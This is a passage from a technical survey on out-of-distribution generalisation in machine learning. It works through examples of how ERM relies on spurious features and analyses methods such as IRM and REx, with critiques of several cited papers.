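where O(·) hides a constant factor. The second term shrinks as the training set grows, but the first does not. It arises because ERM guarantees an average squared error of about ε² over the training inputs, and moving to the test inputs can multiply an average by up to C.

Amortila and colleagues show that ERM can lose this much even when it chooses between only two rules. The first is wrong by ε at every input, while the second is wrong by √C·ε on a region containing 1/C of the training inputs and exactly right elsewhere. Both have a squared training error of ε², and a tiny adjustment makes ERM choose the second. If all the test inputs come from the region where that rule is wrong, its squared error becomes Cε². For example, with ε = 0.05 and C = 25, the chosen rule is wrong by 0.25 on 4% of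 the training inputs. Its squared error rises from 0.0025 in training to 0.0625 at test time, while the rejected rule's would have stayed at 0.0025.

When the mean of a Gaussian moves, the density ratio grows without limit in one tail. The bound therefore gives no guarantee for the straight-line example, even though the error in that example is finite at any given δ.

Another training method can avoid the amplification. Amortila and colleagues compare each pair of candidate rules only on inputs where their predictions differ noticeably, so slightly better predictions everywhere else cannot offset large errors in one region. With enough data, the resulting error is proportional to ε² and does not depend on C. The method needs no information about the test environment, but it requires some candidate to be close to f* at every input, not just on average over the training data.

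### What unlimited data would change

More data from the same environments removes only some of these causes. The table covers the case where the mix of environments and the set of candidate rules stay fixed as the training set grows.

| Cause of the loss | Effect of unlimited data |
|---|---|
| Invariant features predict the label only partly | Remains, because the environment-dependent feature still lowers the average loss |
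| Minority examples are easier to fit | Disappears if a gap separates the classes, because the minority comes to include equally hard examples |
| Gradient descent discards the feature slowly | Remains for any finite training time |
| Invariant features are very small | Remains if the weight penalty or the training time stays fixed |
| A large model memorises the exceptions | Disappears, because a model of fixed size can no longer memorise them all |
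| Random label noise makes invariant rules costlier to fit | Disappears along with memorisation |
| No candidate rule matches the true relation | Remains |

An experimenter can use these differences to diagnose why a simulated model relies on the spurious feature. If the reliance shrinks as the training set grows, a likely cause is memorisation or a shortage of hard minority examples. If it shrinks only with longer training, slow optimisation is more likely. If it persists after both changes, probably either the invariant features only partly predict the label or the model can learn only a restricted set of rules.

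### When a rule does carry over

Most changes in the inputs do not make a classifier fail. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) gives the example of a network trained to tell cats from dogs on images whose top-left pixel is always red. Nobody expects it to confuse the animals when that pixel turns yellow. But a rule that swaps its answers whenever the pixel is not red would fit the training data equally well, so the data alone cannot explain the network's success. The paper proposes that training tends to produce sparse rules, which depend on few features.

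Suppose the true rule f uses at most k of n features, and the learner considers only rules that do the same. Let d be the VC dimension of the rules available on any k features. If the number of training examples is at least a constant times

$$\frac{d+k\log n}{\epsilon}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta\epsilon},$$

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every such rule h that fits all the training examples has an error of at most ε in the test environment. The guarantee holds for every test environment in which the features used by h or f have the same joint distribution as in training. All other features may change without limit. The proof is short: whether h and f disagree on an example depends only on the features that one of them uses, so the probability of disagreement is the same in both environments.

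This guarantee can hold even when distances between whole environments are useless. If one irrelevant pixel changes from always red to always yellow, the total variation distance between the environments is 1, its maximum, but a rule that ignores the pixel is unaffected. The guarantee depends on the number of irrelevant features only through log n, so it weakens only modestly when a learner has to search through many of them.

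The condition has to cover the features that the learned rule uses, as well as those that the true rule uses. Suppose the label equals a binary feature x₁, and a second feature x₂ is 0 throughout training. The rule "x₁ if x₂ = 0, otherwise the opposite of x₁" then fits every training example. If x₂ is 1 throughout testing, the rule is wrong on every test example, even though the distribution of x₁ has not changed.

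Aaronson and colleagues also allow the relevant features to change somewhat, provided that events common enough at test time were not too rare in training. If r is the smallest ratio of training probability to test probability among events with a test probability of at least ε, the number of examples required grows roughly in proportion to 1/r. Another version uses directions in the input space instead of individual features, so it still applies after a rotation has mixed the features, but the number of examples required can then grow in proportion to n.

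When no rule predicts the labels perfectly, the theorem guarantees an error of at most (opt + λ)/r + ε, where opt is the lowest training error and λ is the lowest combined error of any single rule in the two environments. Suppose the learner in the worked example may use only one feature. The invariant feature is right on 84.1% of the pooled data and the environment-dependent one on 81.2%, so ERM chooses the invariant feature. The restriction to one feature therefore removes the dependence that caused pooled ERM to fail, and accuracy stays at 84.1% after any reversal. The theorem's guarantee is much weaker, an error of at most 15.9% + 31.7% = 47.6% plus ε.

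Sparsity helped here only because the invariant feature was the better single predictor. If the training means were 1.5 and 2 instead, the environment-dependent feature would predict correctly 95.5% of the time, and the same restriction would make ERM use only that feature. If the mean then reversed to m = −1, accuracy would fall to 15.9%, which is worse than that of a pooled rule that used both features.

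## Do more, or more varied, training environments help?

In the Gaussian model with one feature of each type, pooled least squares weights the environment-dependent feature by m̄/(1 + v) relative to the invariant one, where m̄ and v are the average and variance of the environment-dependent feature's training means. For a given m̄ and v, the number of environments does not affect this ratio. Ten environments, half with a mean of 0.5 and half with a mean of 1.5, therefore give the same classifier as the original two, apart from sampling error.

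Spreading the means further apart does reduce the weight, provided their average stays the same:

| Training means | v | Weight | Accuracy at m = 1 | Accuracy at m = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 92.1% | 50.0% |
| 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 92.0% | 56.2% |
| 0 and 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 91.0% | 67.3% |
| −1 and 3 | 4 | 0.2 | 88.0% | 78.4% |

The widest spread raises accuracy by 22 points when the feature reverses (m = −1) and lowers it by four points where the feature still helps. The comparison slightly favours the widest spread, because m = −1 is one of its training environments. But the advantage also holds outside the training range. At m = −2, the classifier trained on m = −1 and 3 is 72.2% accurate, compared with 32.0% for the one trained on 0.5 and 1.5.

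A new environment usually changes the average as well as the spread. Suppose a third environment of equal size is added to those at 0.5 and 1.5. If its mean is 1, the spread shrinks and accuracy at m = −1 falls from 56.2% to 54.3%. A mean of 3 and a mean of −1 both raise v to 1.06, but accuracy at m = −1 is 55.8% with the environment at 3 and 79.6% with the one at −1. The environment at 3 also raises the average, which nearly cancels the effect of the larger spread. If the environment at −1 supplies only 5% of the examples instead of a third, accuracy there is 62.3%.

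In practice, training environments are often whichever ones were available, which resembles random sampling. If their means are independent draws from a distribution with mean M and variance V, the weight approaches M/(1 + V) as the number of environments grows. If the distribution is symmetric about zero, M is zero, so the weight shrinks to zero, though slowly. With E environments and V = 1, the weight's magnitude is typically about 0.35 for E = 3, 0.17 for E = 10 and 0.05 for E = 100, and its sign is random. In a test environment with a mean of size 1 and opposite in sign to the weight, accuracy is about 73%, 79% and 83% respectively, approaching the invariant-only accuracy of 84.1%.

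If the feature tends to point the same way in every environment, as grass does for cows, adding environments does not stop the model from relying on it. With M = 1 and V = 1, the weight settles at 0.5 and accuracy after a reversal at 67.3%, however many environments the experimenter adds. The small-margin problem of Aubin and colleagues draws its means symmetrically about zero, which is the favourable case. Pooled ERM will therefore improve with the number of environments on a benchmark of that kind, but the result will not carry over to data in which the environments share a bias.

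### Does a larger shift bring ERM close to invariant prediction?

Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, argue that a large shift among the training environments makes ERM carry over to new ones. They offer this to explain why Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that carefully tuned ERM often matches methods designed for new environments. They support the argument with theorems, a regression experiment and a version of Colored MNIST.

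The main theorem concerns E environments without label noise. In environment i, a function s_i gives the correct label for every input. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are, is at most α between any two environments, and α itself is at most log((E − 1)/2). For any learned rule ŝ, the theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\frac1E\sum_{i=1}^{E}\mathbf 1\{d(\hat s,s_i)\ge\varepsilon\}\ \le\ 1-\frac{\alpha+\log 2}{\log(E-1)}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2E}},$$

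where d measures how much two rules differ. The left-hand side is the share of environments in which the learned rule is noticeably wrong. The right-hand side falls as α rises, which is the basis for the claim that more shift helps.

The theorem cannot be correct as stated. With 1,001 environments, α = log 500 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.039. Identical environments satisfy the condition, because α is only an upper limit on the shift. The theorem covers any rule, including one that mislabels every input, for which the left-hand side is 1. The proof, in the appendix to *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, starts from Fano's inequality, which gives a minimum for the average error of any estimator, but then wrongly treats this minimum as the average error itself. The minimum falls as the shift grows, which allows a lower error but does not guarantee one. A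 companion theorem for noisy binary labels relies on the same step.

Zheng and Teng also state that the ERM solution is an invariant predictor when the causal relation between inputs and label is linear and nothing else disturbs it. Least squares recovers the causal coefficients only if the noise in the label is uncorrelated with every input. This fails in their own regression example, which is a form of the chain of Arjovsky and colleagues:

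$$y=\gamma z_1+\varepsilon_1,\qquad z_2=y+\varepsilon_2,\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon_1)=b,\quad \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon_2)=c$$

The input z₂ contains the label's noise ε₁, and within one environment least squares gives it a weight of b/(b + c). If b is the same everywhere and c varies between environments of equal size, the pooled weight is

$$\frac{b}{b+\bar c},$$

where c̄ is the average of c. (Zheng and Teng average the ratio instead, which is not quite the pooled solution.)

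The experiment sets b = 1 and compares three training environments with thirty. The noise in z₂ has standard deviations 1, 2 and 3 in the small set, and 1 to 30 in the large one. The paper describes these numbers as variances, but its reported errors fit standard deviations. The formula gives z₂ a weight of 0.18 in the small set and 0.003 in the large one. Zheng and Teng report weights of around 0.2 for the small set, and a model much closer to the true one for the large set.

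The improvement comes from the higher average noise, not from its variation across environments. In the small set c̄ is 4.67, and a single environment with c = 4.67 would produce the same weight of 0.18. Thirty identical environments with c = 315, the average in the large set, would produce the same weight of 0.003. Variation in a feature's noise affects pooled least squares only through the average, whereas variation in its class means adds to the feature's total variance. The code in the appendix multiplies the noise in y by the same number as the noise in z₂, so b̄ equals c̄ and the weight is one half, however much the environments differ.

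Here too, pooled ERM trained on the small set had lower error than the causal rule in its three training environments but higher error in a fourth. Its errors were 14.7, 16.3 and 19.4 in the training environments and 23.3 in the fourth, where the noise had a standard deviation of 4. The causal rule has an expected squared error of 20 in every environment, because the experiment uses twenty copies of the example at once and predicts the sum of their labels.

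In the Colored MNIST experiment, Zheng and Teng trained on colour flip rates of 0.1 and 0.5 in one case and 0.1 and 0.2 in the other, and tested both at 0.9:

| Training rates | Average agreement of colour | ERM accuracy at 0.1 | ERM accuracy at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 85% | 83.6% | 28.3% |
| 0.1 and 0.5 | 70% | 76.3% | 49.5% |

The wider spread raised accuracy by 21 points in the reversed environment and lowered it by 7 points where colour is reliable. But it also lowered the average agreement between colour and label. Digit shape predicts the label at most 75% of the time, so colour was a better predictor than shape in the narrower training set but not in the wider one.

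Only the average rate can matter for pooled ERM here. If the environments are of equal size, pooling rates of 0.1 and 0.5 gives the same distribution as pooling two environments that both have a rate of 0.3. Colour has only two values, so its average agreement with the label determines its whole distribution within each class. Differences between environments therefore cannot add variance in the way they do for a Gaussian feature.

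A longer series of runs has the same problem. Zheng and Teng kept one rate at 0.1 and raised the other, increasing the difference between them from 0.1 to 0.55. Accuracy at 0.9 rose from 28% to 56%, while accuracy at 0.1 fell from 84% to 73% and average colour agreement fell from 85% to 62.5%. Their regression showed a highly significant effect of the second rate, but the average rate and the difference rise together when the first rate is fixed, so no regression on these data can separate their effects. An experiment that varied the difference while holding the average rate at 0.3 would separate them, and pooled ERM's expected accuracy should not change.

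Even the better classifier depended on colour. When Zheng and Teng swapped the colours of the test images, its accuracy at a rate of 0.1 fell from 76.3% to 43.6%. The accuracy of the classifier trained on the narrower range of rates fell from 83.6% to 28.9%.

### Which directions need to vary

With several environment-dependent features, the direction of the variation matters as well as its amount. If **m̄** is the vector of average training means and V is the covariance matrix of the means across environments, pooled least squares gives these features weights proportional to (I + V)⁻¹**m̄**. Variation shrinks the weights only in the directions in which the means vary. The table shows three training sets with one invariant and two environment-dependent features. In all three, the mean of each environment-dependent feature averages 1 across environments, with a variance of 0.25. The last column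 gives accuracy when both means are −1.

| Training means of the two features | What varies | Weights | Accuracy after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5) | Only their difference | (1, 1, 1) | 28.2% |
| All four combinations of 0.5 and 1.5 | Sum and difference | (1, 0.8, 0.8) | 34.6% |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (1.5, 1.5) | Only their sum | (1, 0.67, 0.67) | 40.4% |

When one feature's mean rises as the other's falls, the sum of the two features is equally informative in both environments. Pooled ERM relies on this sum as much as it would if neither mean had changed, even though each feature alone looks unstable.

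There is some evidence of this pattern outside Gaussian data. *Divergent Paths* (2026) describes a model that predicts whether an AI agent's attempt at a task will succeed, using records of the agent at work. Adding records from a second agent model to the training data raised its score on an unseen agent model from 0.795 to 0.835. Chance is 0.5, and the score for familiar agents was about 0.86. On new kinds of task, from benchmarks missing from training, the model did no better than an untrained encoder, however large the training pool was.

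Variety can also have a different effect when several rules fit the training data perfectly. *Facts in Stats* (2025) found that language models trained for long enough reached 100% accuracy on familiar data at any level of diversity, but their solutions carried over to unfamiliar data only when diversity was higher. The paper does not establish whether diversity stops the bad solutions from fitting the training data or only makes the good ones easier to reach. Neither can happen in the Gaussian model, because pooled training has a single best rule and variety can only change that rule.

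### Recovering the invariant features

A learner that knows which environment each example came from can use variation that pooled ERM cannot. With means of 0.5 and 1.5 and enough data, comparing the two environments shows that one feature has changed and the other has not. Zhou and colleagues ask how much variation and data this comparison needs. Their results are about recovering the invariant features and do not predict the accuracy of pooled ERM.

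In their main model there are d input dimensions, of which k are invariant. The label is a linear function of the invariant part plus noise, and the remaining inputs in environment e are

$$x_{\text{dep}}=\mu_e\,y+\text{noise}.$$

The environments differ only in the vector μ_e, and γ again measures their separation in single coordinates. If μ_e is the same in every environment, γ is zero and all the environments have the same distribution, so no amount of data can identify the invariant part.

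To state their condition on directions, Zhou and colleagues collect the differences between environments in a matrix,

$$F=\sum_{e<e'}(\mu_e-\mu_{e'})(\mu_e-\mu_{e'})^{\top},$$

and prove that the invariant part is identifiable, apart from exceptional coincidences, if F has full rank. This means that the differences between environments must cover every environment-dependent direction. With E environments the rank is at most E − 1, so the condition needs at least d − k + 1 of them. The number of environments matters here because each new one can expose at most one new direction.

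Pooled ERM needs variation in fewer directions than recovery does, only those where the average link to the label is not zero, because it gives the others no weight. In the third row of the table, the difference between the two features never varies, but this does no harm because the difference never carries information about the label. But where pooled ERM does need variation, the variation must be large compared with the average link, while recovery needs only some variation and enough data to detect it.

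How much data is enough depends on γ. If the variation is adequate in every direction, the critical number of examples per environment is proportional to

$$n^*\propto\frac{k(d-k)}{E\,\gamma^2}.$$

Below half this number, every method has a large error in the worst case. Above twice this number, some method has a squared error of at most a constant times k(d − k)/(nEγ²), where n is the number of examples per environment. Halving γ therefore quadruples the data required. The bound depends on n and E only through the total number of examples, nE, so dividing the same examples among more environments doesn't help unless the new environments increase γ or cover a missing direction.

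Zhou and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with four environments and 20 features, four of them invariant. They measured what share of the features a method selected were truly invariant. Raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased this share from 20%, the level expected from random selection, to 100%. Changing other factors one at a time had smaller effects. Increasing the data from 200 examples to 2,000 raised the share from 70% to 100%, and a tenfold increase in the signal-to-noise ratio raised it from 75% to 93%.

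The full-rank condition would have required 17 environments in this experiment, so the theorem does not explain why the methods succeeded with four. They probably succeeded because they only had to choose among individual features. Two environments are enough for that if every environment-dependent feature changes noticeably between them. When a rotation mixes the features, the learner has to find directions instead, and four environments could expose at most three of the sixteen.

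Like Zheng and Teng's experiments, the image experiments confound the spread of the environments with their average. On Colored MNIST, Zhou and colleagues used the difference between colour flip rates in training as a stand-in for γ. ERM's accuracy on the worst group of test images rose from 54% with no difference to 76% with a difference of 0.8. Two rates that differ by 0.8 must average between 0.4 and 0.6, so if the training set has two environments of equal size, colour is almost useless for predicting the label in the pooled data. For CelebA and Waterbirds, "high diversity" means that the bias shared by the environments falls from 0.9 to zero. ERM's worst-group accuracy rose from 76% to 89% on CelebA and from 68% to 84% on Waterbirds. This is evidence that a weaker average bias helps, but these two comparisons do not test the effect of spread.

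Recovering the invariant solution can also take too long. In *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any set of features has the same non-zero least-squares coefficients in two environments. No fast algorithm can therefore handle every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The problem stays hard when all the covariances are known exactly, and even when the data determine the invariant solution uniquely. Pooled least squares, by contrast, only requires solving one set of linear equations.

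Zhou and colleagues construct cases that an exhaustive search can solve with a moderate amount of data but no fast algorithm can, under a further assumption. They start from a problem in which the label depends on one hidden direction that involves only a few inputs, and assume that no fast algorithm can find this direction. They then add one input whose link to the label differs between environments. Any fast method that recovered the invariant direction would also find the hidden one, contradicting the assumption. Two environments are enough. The added input is easy to detect, so the difficulty comes entirely from the hidden direction, which would be just as hard to find in a single environment. In their synthetic tests, exhaustive search needed up to 27 times fewer examples than the best fast method.

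Simple methods may still work on data that is easier than these worst cases. *The Implicit Bias of Heterogeneity towards Invariance* (Xu, Gu and Fang, 2024) shows that ordinary gradient descent can discard a changing signal if each batch comes from one environment. In the problem studied, the learner estimates a matrix made up of a fixed part and a part that varies between environments. Gradient descent on pooled batches learns the fixed part plus the average of the varying part. With single-environment batches and large steps, it can learn the fixed part alone.

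A version with a single number shows why. While the learned component is small, each step multiplies it by about 1 + ηs, where η is the step size and s is the strength of the signal in the current environment. Suppose s alternates between 3 and −1. With η = 0.8, the component is multiplied by 3.4 and then by 0.2, so it shrinks by about a third every two steps. Pooled batches keep s at its average of 1, so the component grows by a factor of 1.8 per step. Small steps do not cause the shrinkage, since with η = 0.1 the alternating factors are 1.3 and 0.9 and the component grows. Xu and colleagues' theorem requires the variance of the signal across environments to be large compared with its average. Pooled ERM has a similar requirement in the Gaussian model, but it only reduces the signal's weight, whereas their method removes the signal completely.

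### Interpolation and extrapolation

A common belief is that ERM copes with test environments that lie between the training environments and fails on those that lie beyond them. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, make this precise by combining the training distributions P_e with weights that add up to 1:

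$$P_\lambda=\sum_e\lambda_e P_e,\qquad \sum_e\lambda_e=1$$

Interpolation allows only weights of zero or more, so the test environment is a mixture of the training environments. Extrapolation also allows negative weights down to −α.

Colored MNIST fits this definition exactly, because its environments are mixtures of two extreme ones. Extrapolating to a flip rate of 0.9 from 0.1 and 0.2 takes weights of −7 and 8. Extrapolating from 0.1 and 0.5 takes weights of only −1 and 2, so a wider spread of training environments brings the same test environment closer in this sense. The Gaussian environments do not fit the definition, because a mixture of two Gaussians with different means is not Gaussian. Even the environment at m = 1 is not a mixture of those at 0.5 and 1.5.

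A fixed classifier's risk on a mixture of training environments is linear in the mixture weights, so the worst mixture is always one of the training environments. A single test therefore reveals little about interpolation, so Rosenfeld and colleagues study a repeated game instead. In each round, the learner chooses a rule, and an adversary then chooses a combination of the environments. The learner incurs the resulting risk and then sees the combination. The learner's regret after T rounds is its total risk minus that of the best single rule in hindsight.

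If each environment's loss is strongly convex (curved at least as much as some fixed parabola), the lowest regret that any learner can guarantee under interpolation grows like log T. ERM on all the environments seen so far achieves this rate, adding regret of order 1/t in round t. The lower bound depends on how strongly the training environments' losses favour different rules, and not directly on the number of environments. Environments with similar best rules therefore allow a smaller regret.

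Extrapolation is harder, mainly because subtracting one convex loss from another can leave a function with many separate minima. If the adversary can react to each choice, no algorithm can guarantee that average regret per round falls to zero. Such a guarantee is possible but NP-hard to achieve when the adversary must fix the whole sequence in advance. Ignoring computing time, the best achievable regret then grows like √T, and ERM with random noise added to its objective achieves this rate. After 10,000 rounds, √T is 100 and log T is about 9, so average regret is small in both cases, up to constant factors.

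These results are consistent with the failures of pooled ERM after a reversal. The learner in the game retrains after every round, whereas an accuracy curve measures a fixed classifier. The learner is also compared with a single rule for the whole sequence, and that rule may itself do badly in a particular environment. Because ERM is optimal in their game but fails in practice, Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that reweighting the training distributions may suit shifts among known subpopulations but is probably the wrong model for new environments.

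## Do training methods that seek invariance lose less accuracy?

Several training methods use the environment each example came from, which pooled ERM doesn't use, to look for a rule that works the same way in every training environment. If such a method found the invariant-only classifier, its accuracy curve would be flat. In the worked example with training means of 0.5 and 1.5, its accuracy would stay at 84.1% even after a reversal to m = −1, where pooled ERM's accuracy drops to 56.2%.

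### What IRM and REx add to the average loss

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, splits a classifier into a feature map Φ and a linear classifier β that acts on its output. Rosenfeld and colleagues write the objective for E training environments as

$$\min_{\Phi,\beta}\ \frac1E\sum_e R_e(\Phi,\beta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \beta\in\arg\min_{\beta'}R_e(\Phi,\beta')\ \text{ for every } e.$$

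The constraint requires β to be the best linear classifier on these features in each environment separately. Suppose the feature map in the worked example outputs a single score, a·z_c + b·z_e. Under logistic loss, the best multiplier for that score in an environment with mean m is 2(a + bm)/(a² + b²). This is the same at m = 0.5 and m = 1.5 only if b = 0, so the constraint removes the environment-dependent feature. The pooled logistic weights, about (2, 1.6), violate the constraint because the best multiplier for their score is 0.85 in the weaker environment and 1.34 in the stronger one.

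This constraint is hard to optimise, because it contains a separate minimisation for each environment. The practical version replaces it with a penalty on gradients:

$$\min_{\Phi,\beta}\ \frac1E\sum_e\Big[R_e(\Phi,\beta)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_\beta R_e(\Phi,\beta)\big\|^2\Big]$$

The gradient in environment e is zero when no small change to β would lower the loss there. With λ = 0 and equal amounts of data from each environment, the objective is the same as in pooled ERM. As λ grows, minimising the objective comes closer to enforcing the original constraint, provided the loss is convex in β.

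Risk extrapolation (REx), the method of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, compares the sizes of the losses. Its simpler form, V-REx, minimises the sum of the training risks plus a multiple of their variance:

$$\sum_e R_e+\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_E)$$

Another form of REx minimises the largest weighted sum of the training risks, where the weights add up to 1 but each may be as low as a chosen negative number. With two environments and a lower limit of −1, this sum is twice the larger risk minus the smaller. In the worked example, pooled ERM has error rates of 13.7% and 4.3% and scores 23.1%, while the invariant-only classifier has an error rate of 15.9% in both environments and scores 15.9%. REx therefore favours the invariant-only classifier, whose errors are equal but higher than pooled ERM's in both training environments. If the limit is zero, only the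 larger risk counts, and pooled ERM has the better score, 13.7% against 15.9%.

Equal risks are not always a sign of invariance. In the regression chain, the correct rule's error doubles between the training environments, so REx penalises it, whereas IRM does not. REx has the advantage when only the input distribution changes. The relation between the full input and the label is then already invariant, so IRM adds nothing to ERM, but REx can still push a model of limited capacity to do better in the environment where its loss is highest.

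### How many environments IRM needs

For the Gaussian classification model with a linear mixing function, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that the IRM optimum depends on whether E, the number of training environments, exceeds d_e, the number of environment-dependent dimensions. If E > d_e, then apart from degenerate cases every linear feature map that satisfies the IRM constraint with a non-zero classifier excludes the environment-dependent features, and the optimum is the invariant-only classifier. If E ≤ d_e and the environments' mean vectors are linearly independent, some feature map that uses environment-dependent features satisfies the constraint and gives a lower training risk than the invariant-only classifier, so the IRM optimum also uses such features.

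The construction for E = d_e looks for a direction p in which the environment-dependent features have the same ratio of mean to noise variance in every training environment:

$$p^{\top}\mu_e=\sigma_e^2\,\tilde\mu\quad\text{for every } e,\qquad \|p\|=1$$

There is one equation per environment and one unknown per dimension, so a solution exists. The best logistic weight on the combined feature p·z_e is then 2μ̃ in every training environment, so a feature map that outputs z_c and p·z_e satisfies the constraint exactly. In a new environment, however, p·z_e may have any relation to the label.

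In an earlier example of this case, two environment-dependent features have training means of (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5), and the noise variance is 1. The direction p weights both features equally because their means add up to 2 in both environments. The IRM optimum is therefore the same as the pooled ERM rule, with weights in the ratio (1, 1, 1). It is 95.8% accurate in training and 28.2% accurate when both means become −1.

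Adding a third training environment with means (0.5, 0.5), which sum to 1 rather than 2 as in the first two, makes the invariant-only classifier the IRM optimum. IRM's accuracy after the reversal then rises from 28.2% to 84.1%. Pooled ERM, trained on equal shares of the same three environments, improves only to 36.6%. A third environment at (1, 1) would help neither method, because its means also sum to 2.

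A rule that uses no invariant feature can still satisfy IRM's constraint. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that this holds for a rule based on p·z_e alone when E ≤ d_e. They also show that this rule beats the invariant-only classifier in every training environment where p·z_e is the stronger signal and the classes are not too unbalanced. In the two-environment example, the rule is 92.1% accurate in training, compared with 84.1% for the invariant-only classifier, but only 7.9% accurate after the reversal.

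The threshold improves on the earlier theory of Arjovsky and colleagues, which requires roughly d − r + d/r environments for d inputs and a feature map of rank r. With 1,000 inputs and r = 5, the earlier theory requires about 1,195 environments. If those inputs are a linear function of ten underlying features, five of them environment-dependent, the newer theorem requires six. Data from six hospitals may be available, but hospitals probably differ in many more than five ways.

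### A rule that looks invariant in training

With a nonlinear feature map, having more training environments no longer helps. Rosenfeld and colleagues show this by constructing a classifier. For each class in each training environment, they draw a ball around the mean of the environment-dependent features, large enough to contain nearly all the examples. The classifier uses only the invariant features inside these balls, but outside them it uses the weights that ERM would choose on all the features.

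For noise variance 1 and a number ε > 1 that sets the size of the balls, this classifier differs from the invariant-only classifier on at most a fraction

$$p_\varepsilon=\exp\!\big(-d_e\min\{\varepsilon-1,(\varepsilon-1)^2\}/8\big)$$

of the training distribution. With 100 environment-dependent dimensions and ε = 2, this is fewer than four examples in a million. IRM's gradient penalty is of order p_ε², apart from factors that grow only modestly with the dimension. An experimenter would thus need an enormous sample to tell this classifier from the invariant-only one.

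If a test environment is far enough away, nearly all its examples fall outside the balls. With these numbers, each ball has a radius of √200, or 14.1. If the test means are at least 17.1 from every training class mean, each ball is at least three standard deviations from the test means and contains at most 0.13% of the test examples. Three training environments have six balls, so the classifier agrees with ERM on more than 99% of the test distribution. The theorem's general formula for the remaining fraction, q, is looser and needs larger distances. If the test means also reverse the training means strongly enough, the error rate exceeds 97.5% − q.

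Reversing the environment-dependent mean from μ_e to −μ_e does not by itself meet the distance condition, because it moves the examples of each class into the ball that belonged to the other class. The classifier still uses only the invariant features there, so it keeps its accuracy. The failure the theorem describes requires a diversity shift as well as a reversal, for example a reversed mean three times as long as in training.

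The theorem proves that such a classifier exists, not that gradient descent would find it. A network would have to learn to switch between two rules at a boundary where there is almost no training data. Still, the result shows that a small IRM penalty on the training environments guarantees nothing about distant ones. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend the same argument to REx and related penalties. They add that if the training environments covered the whole range of possible environments, ERM could be expected to do just as well.

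### Results on the linear unit tests

Aubin and colleagues test these methods on three small problems. They compare ERM, the gradient-penalty form of IRM, IGA and ANDMask. IGA penalises differences between the environments' gradients, and ANDMask updates only those weights whose gradient has the same sign in most environments. The "oracle" is their reference classifier, trained with ERM on shuffled features. Each method gets 20 random settings and 10,000 training steps. The table gives average test errors, as squared error for the regression problem and as error rates for the two classification problems.

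| Problem | Environment | ERM | IRM | IGA | ANDMask | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 1 | 1.62 | 0.20 | 4.47 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| | 2 | 14.25 | 11.98 | 18.46 | 11.39 | 11.27 |
| | 3 | 24.22 | 21.27 | 29.48 | 20.28 | 19.93 |
| Cows and camels | 1 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| | 2 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Small invariant margin | 1 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
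| | 2 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.00 |

In the regression problem, IRM removes about 90% of ERM's excess error over the oracle in environment 1, and about 70 to 75% in environments 2 and 3. The large errors in environments 2 and 3 come mostly from label noise, which no method can remove. The oracle's errors are close to 5 × 0.1², 5 × 1.5² and 5 × 2², which suggests that the code uses 0.1, 1.5 and 2 as standard deviations, not variances, and sums the five intermediate values instead of averaging them.

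On the cows and camels problem, no method comes near the oracle. IRM's errors of 0.43, 0.50 and 0.42 match those of a rule based only on the background, which would be wrong on 42.8%, 50% and 42.2% of the examples after shuffling. In the first environment, where 70% of the animals are camels, always answering "camel" would be wrong only 30% of the time. Aubin and colleagues point out that a penalty computed from training error can fail to rule out the background rule, because the background gives very low training error in every environment.

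The small-margin problem has five environment-dependent dimensions and only three environments, so the linear theorem predicts that IRM will fail. When the researchers varied the number of environments from two to ten, IRM and ANDMask approached the best possible error at about six environments, the predicted threshold. IRM did equally well when a rotation had mixed the features, but ANDMask failed. In regression, both methods also came close to the oracle with more environments. On the cows-and-camels problem, ERM still beat both methods, so a shortage of environments was not the obstacle there.

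### Reversed correlations with noisier features

Real shifts may combine several changes. Wang and colleagues designed a method for the mixed shifts in their synthetic tests. It gives more weight to high-loss examples within each environment and uses these weights in the average loss and in an IRM-style gradient penalty. Another term stops the weights from concentrating on a few examples.

The method reached a worst-group accuracy of 68.4% in the hardest of three settings and 73.6% in the easiest. When the researchers applied the weights to the loss but not to the penalty, the figures were 60.5% and 70.3%. The method has not solved the problem, though, because in a separate comparison on the hardest setting, its accuracy in the worst environment averaged 42.3%, with a standard deviation of 22 points between runs. It still beat V-REx's test accuracy in all five runs, by 2.3 points on average.

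The same paper compares ERM with IRM on three real datasets. IRM helped substantially only on CelebA, where the researchers had made smiling correlate strongly with gender in the training data. There it raised worst-case accuracy from 47.1% to 72.2%. On incomes it made almost no difference (78.5% and 78.8%), and on house prices its worst squared error was slightly higher than ERM's (0.657 against 0.642).

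### Keeping ERM's features and changing the last layer

IRM and REx normally retrain the whole network. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, argue that this may be unnecessary, because ERM's features already contain enough information and the problem is the linear layer that combines them. They trained image networks with ERM on several environments, froze the features, and retrained only the last layer on data that included labelled examples from the test environment. Accuracy was 10 to 15 percentage points higher than with the best existing methods, and usually close to that of a network trained end to end with the same access to test examples. Features from before the ERM training gave worse results, so the network's size alone does not explain the gain.

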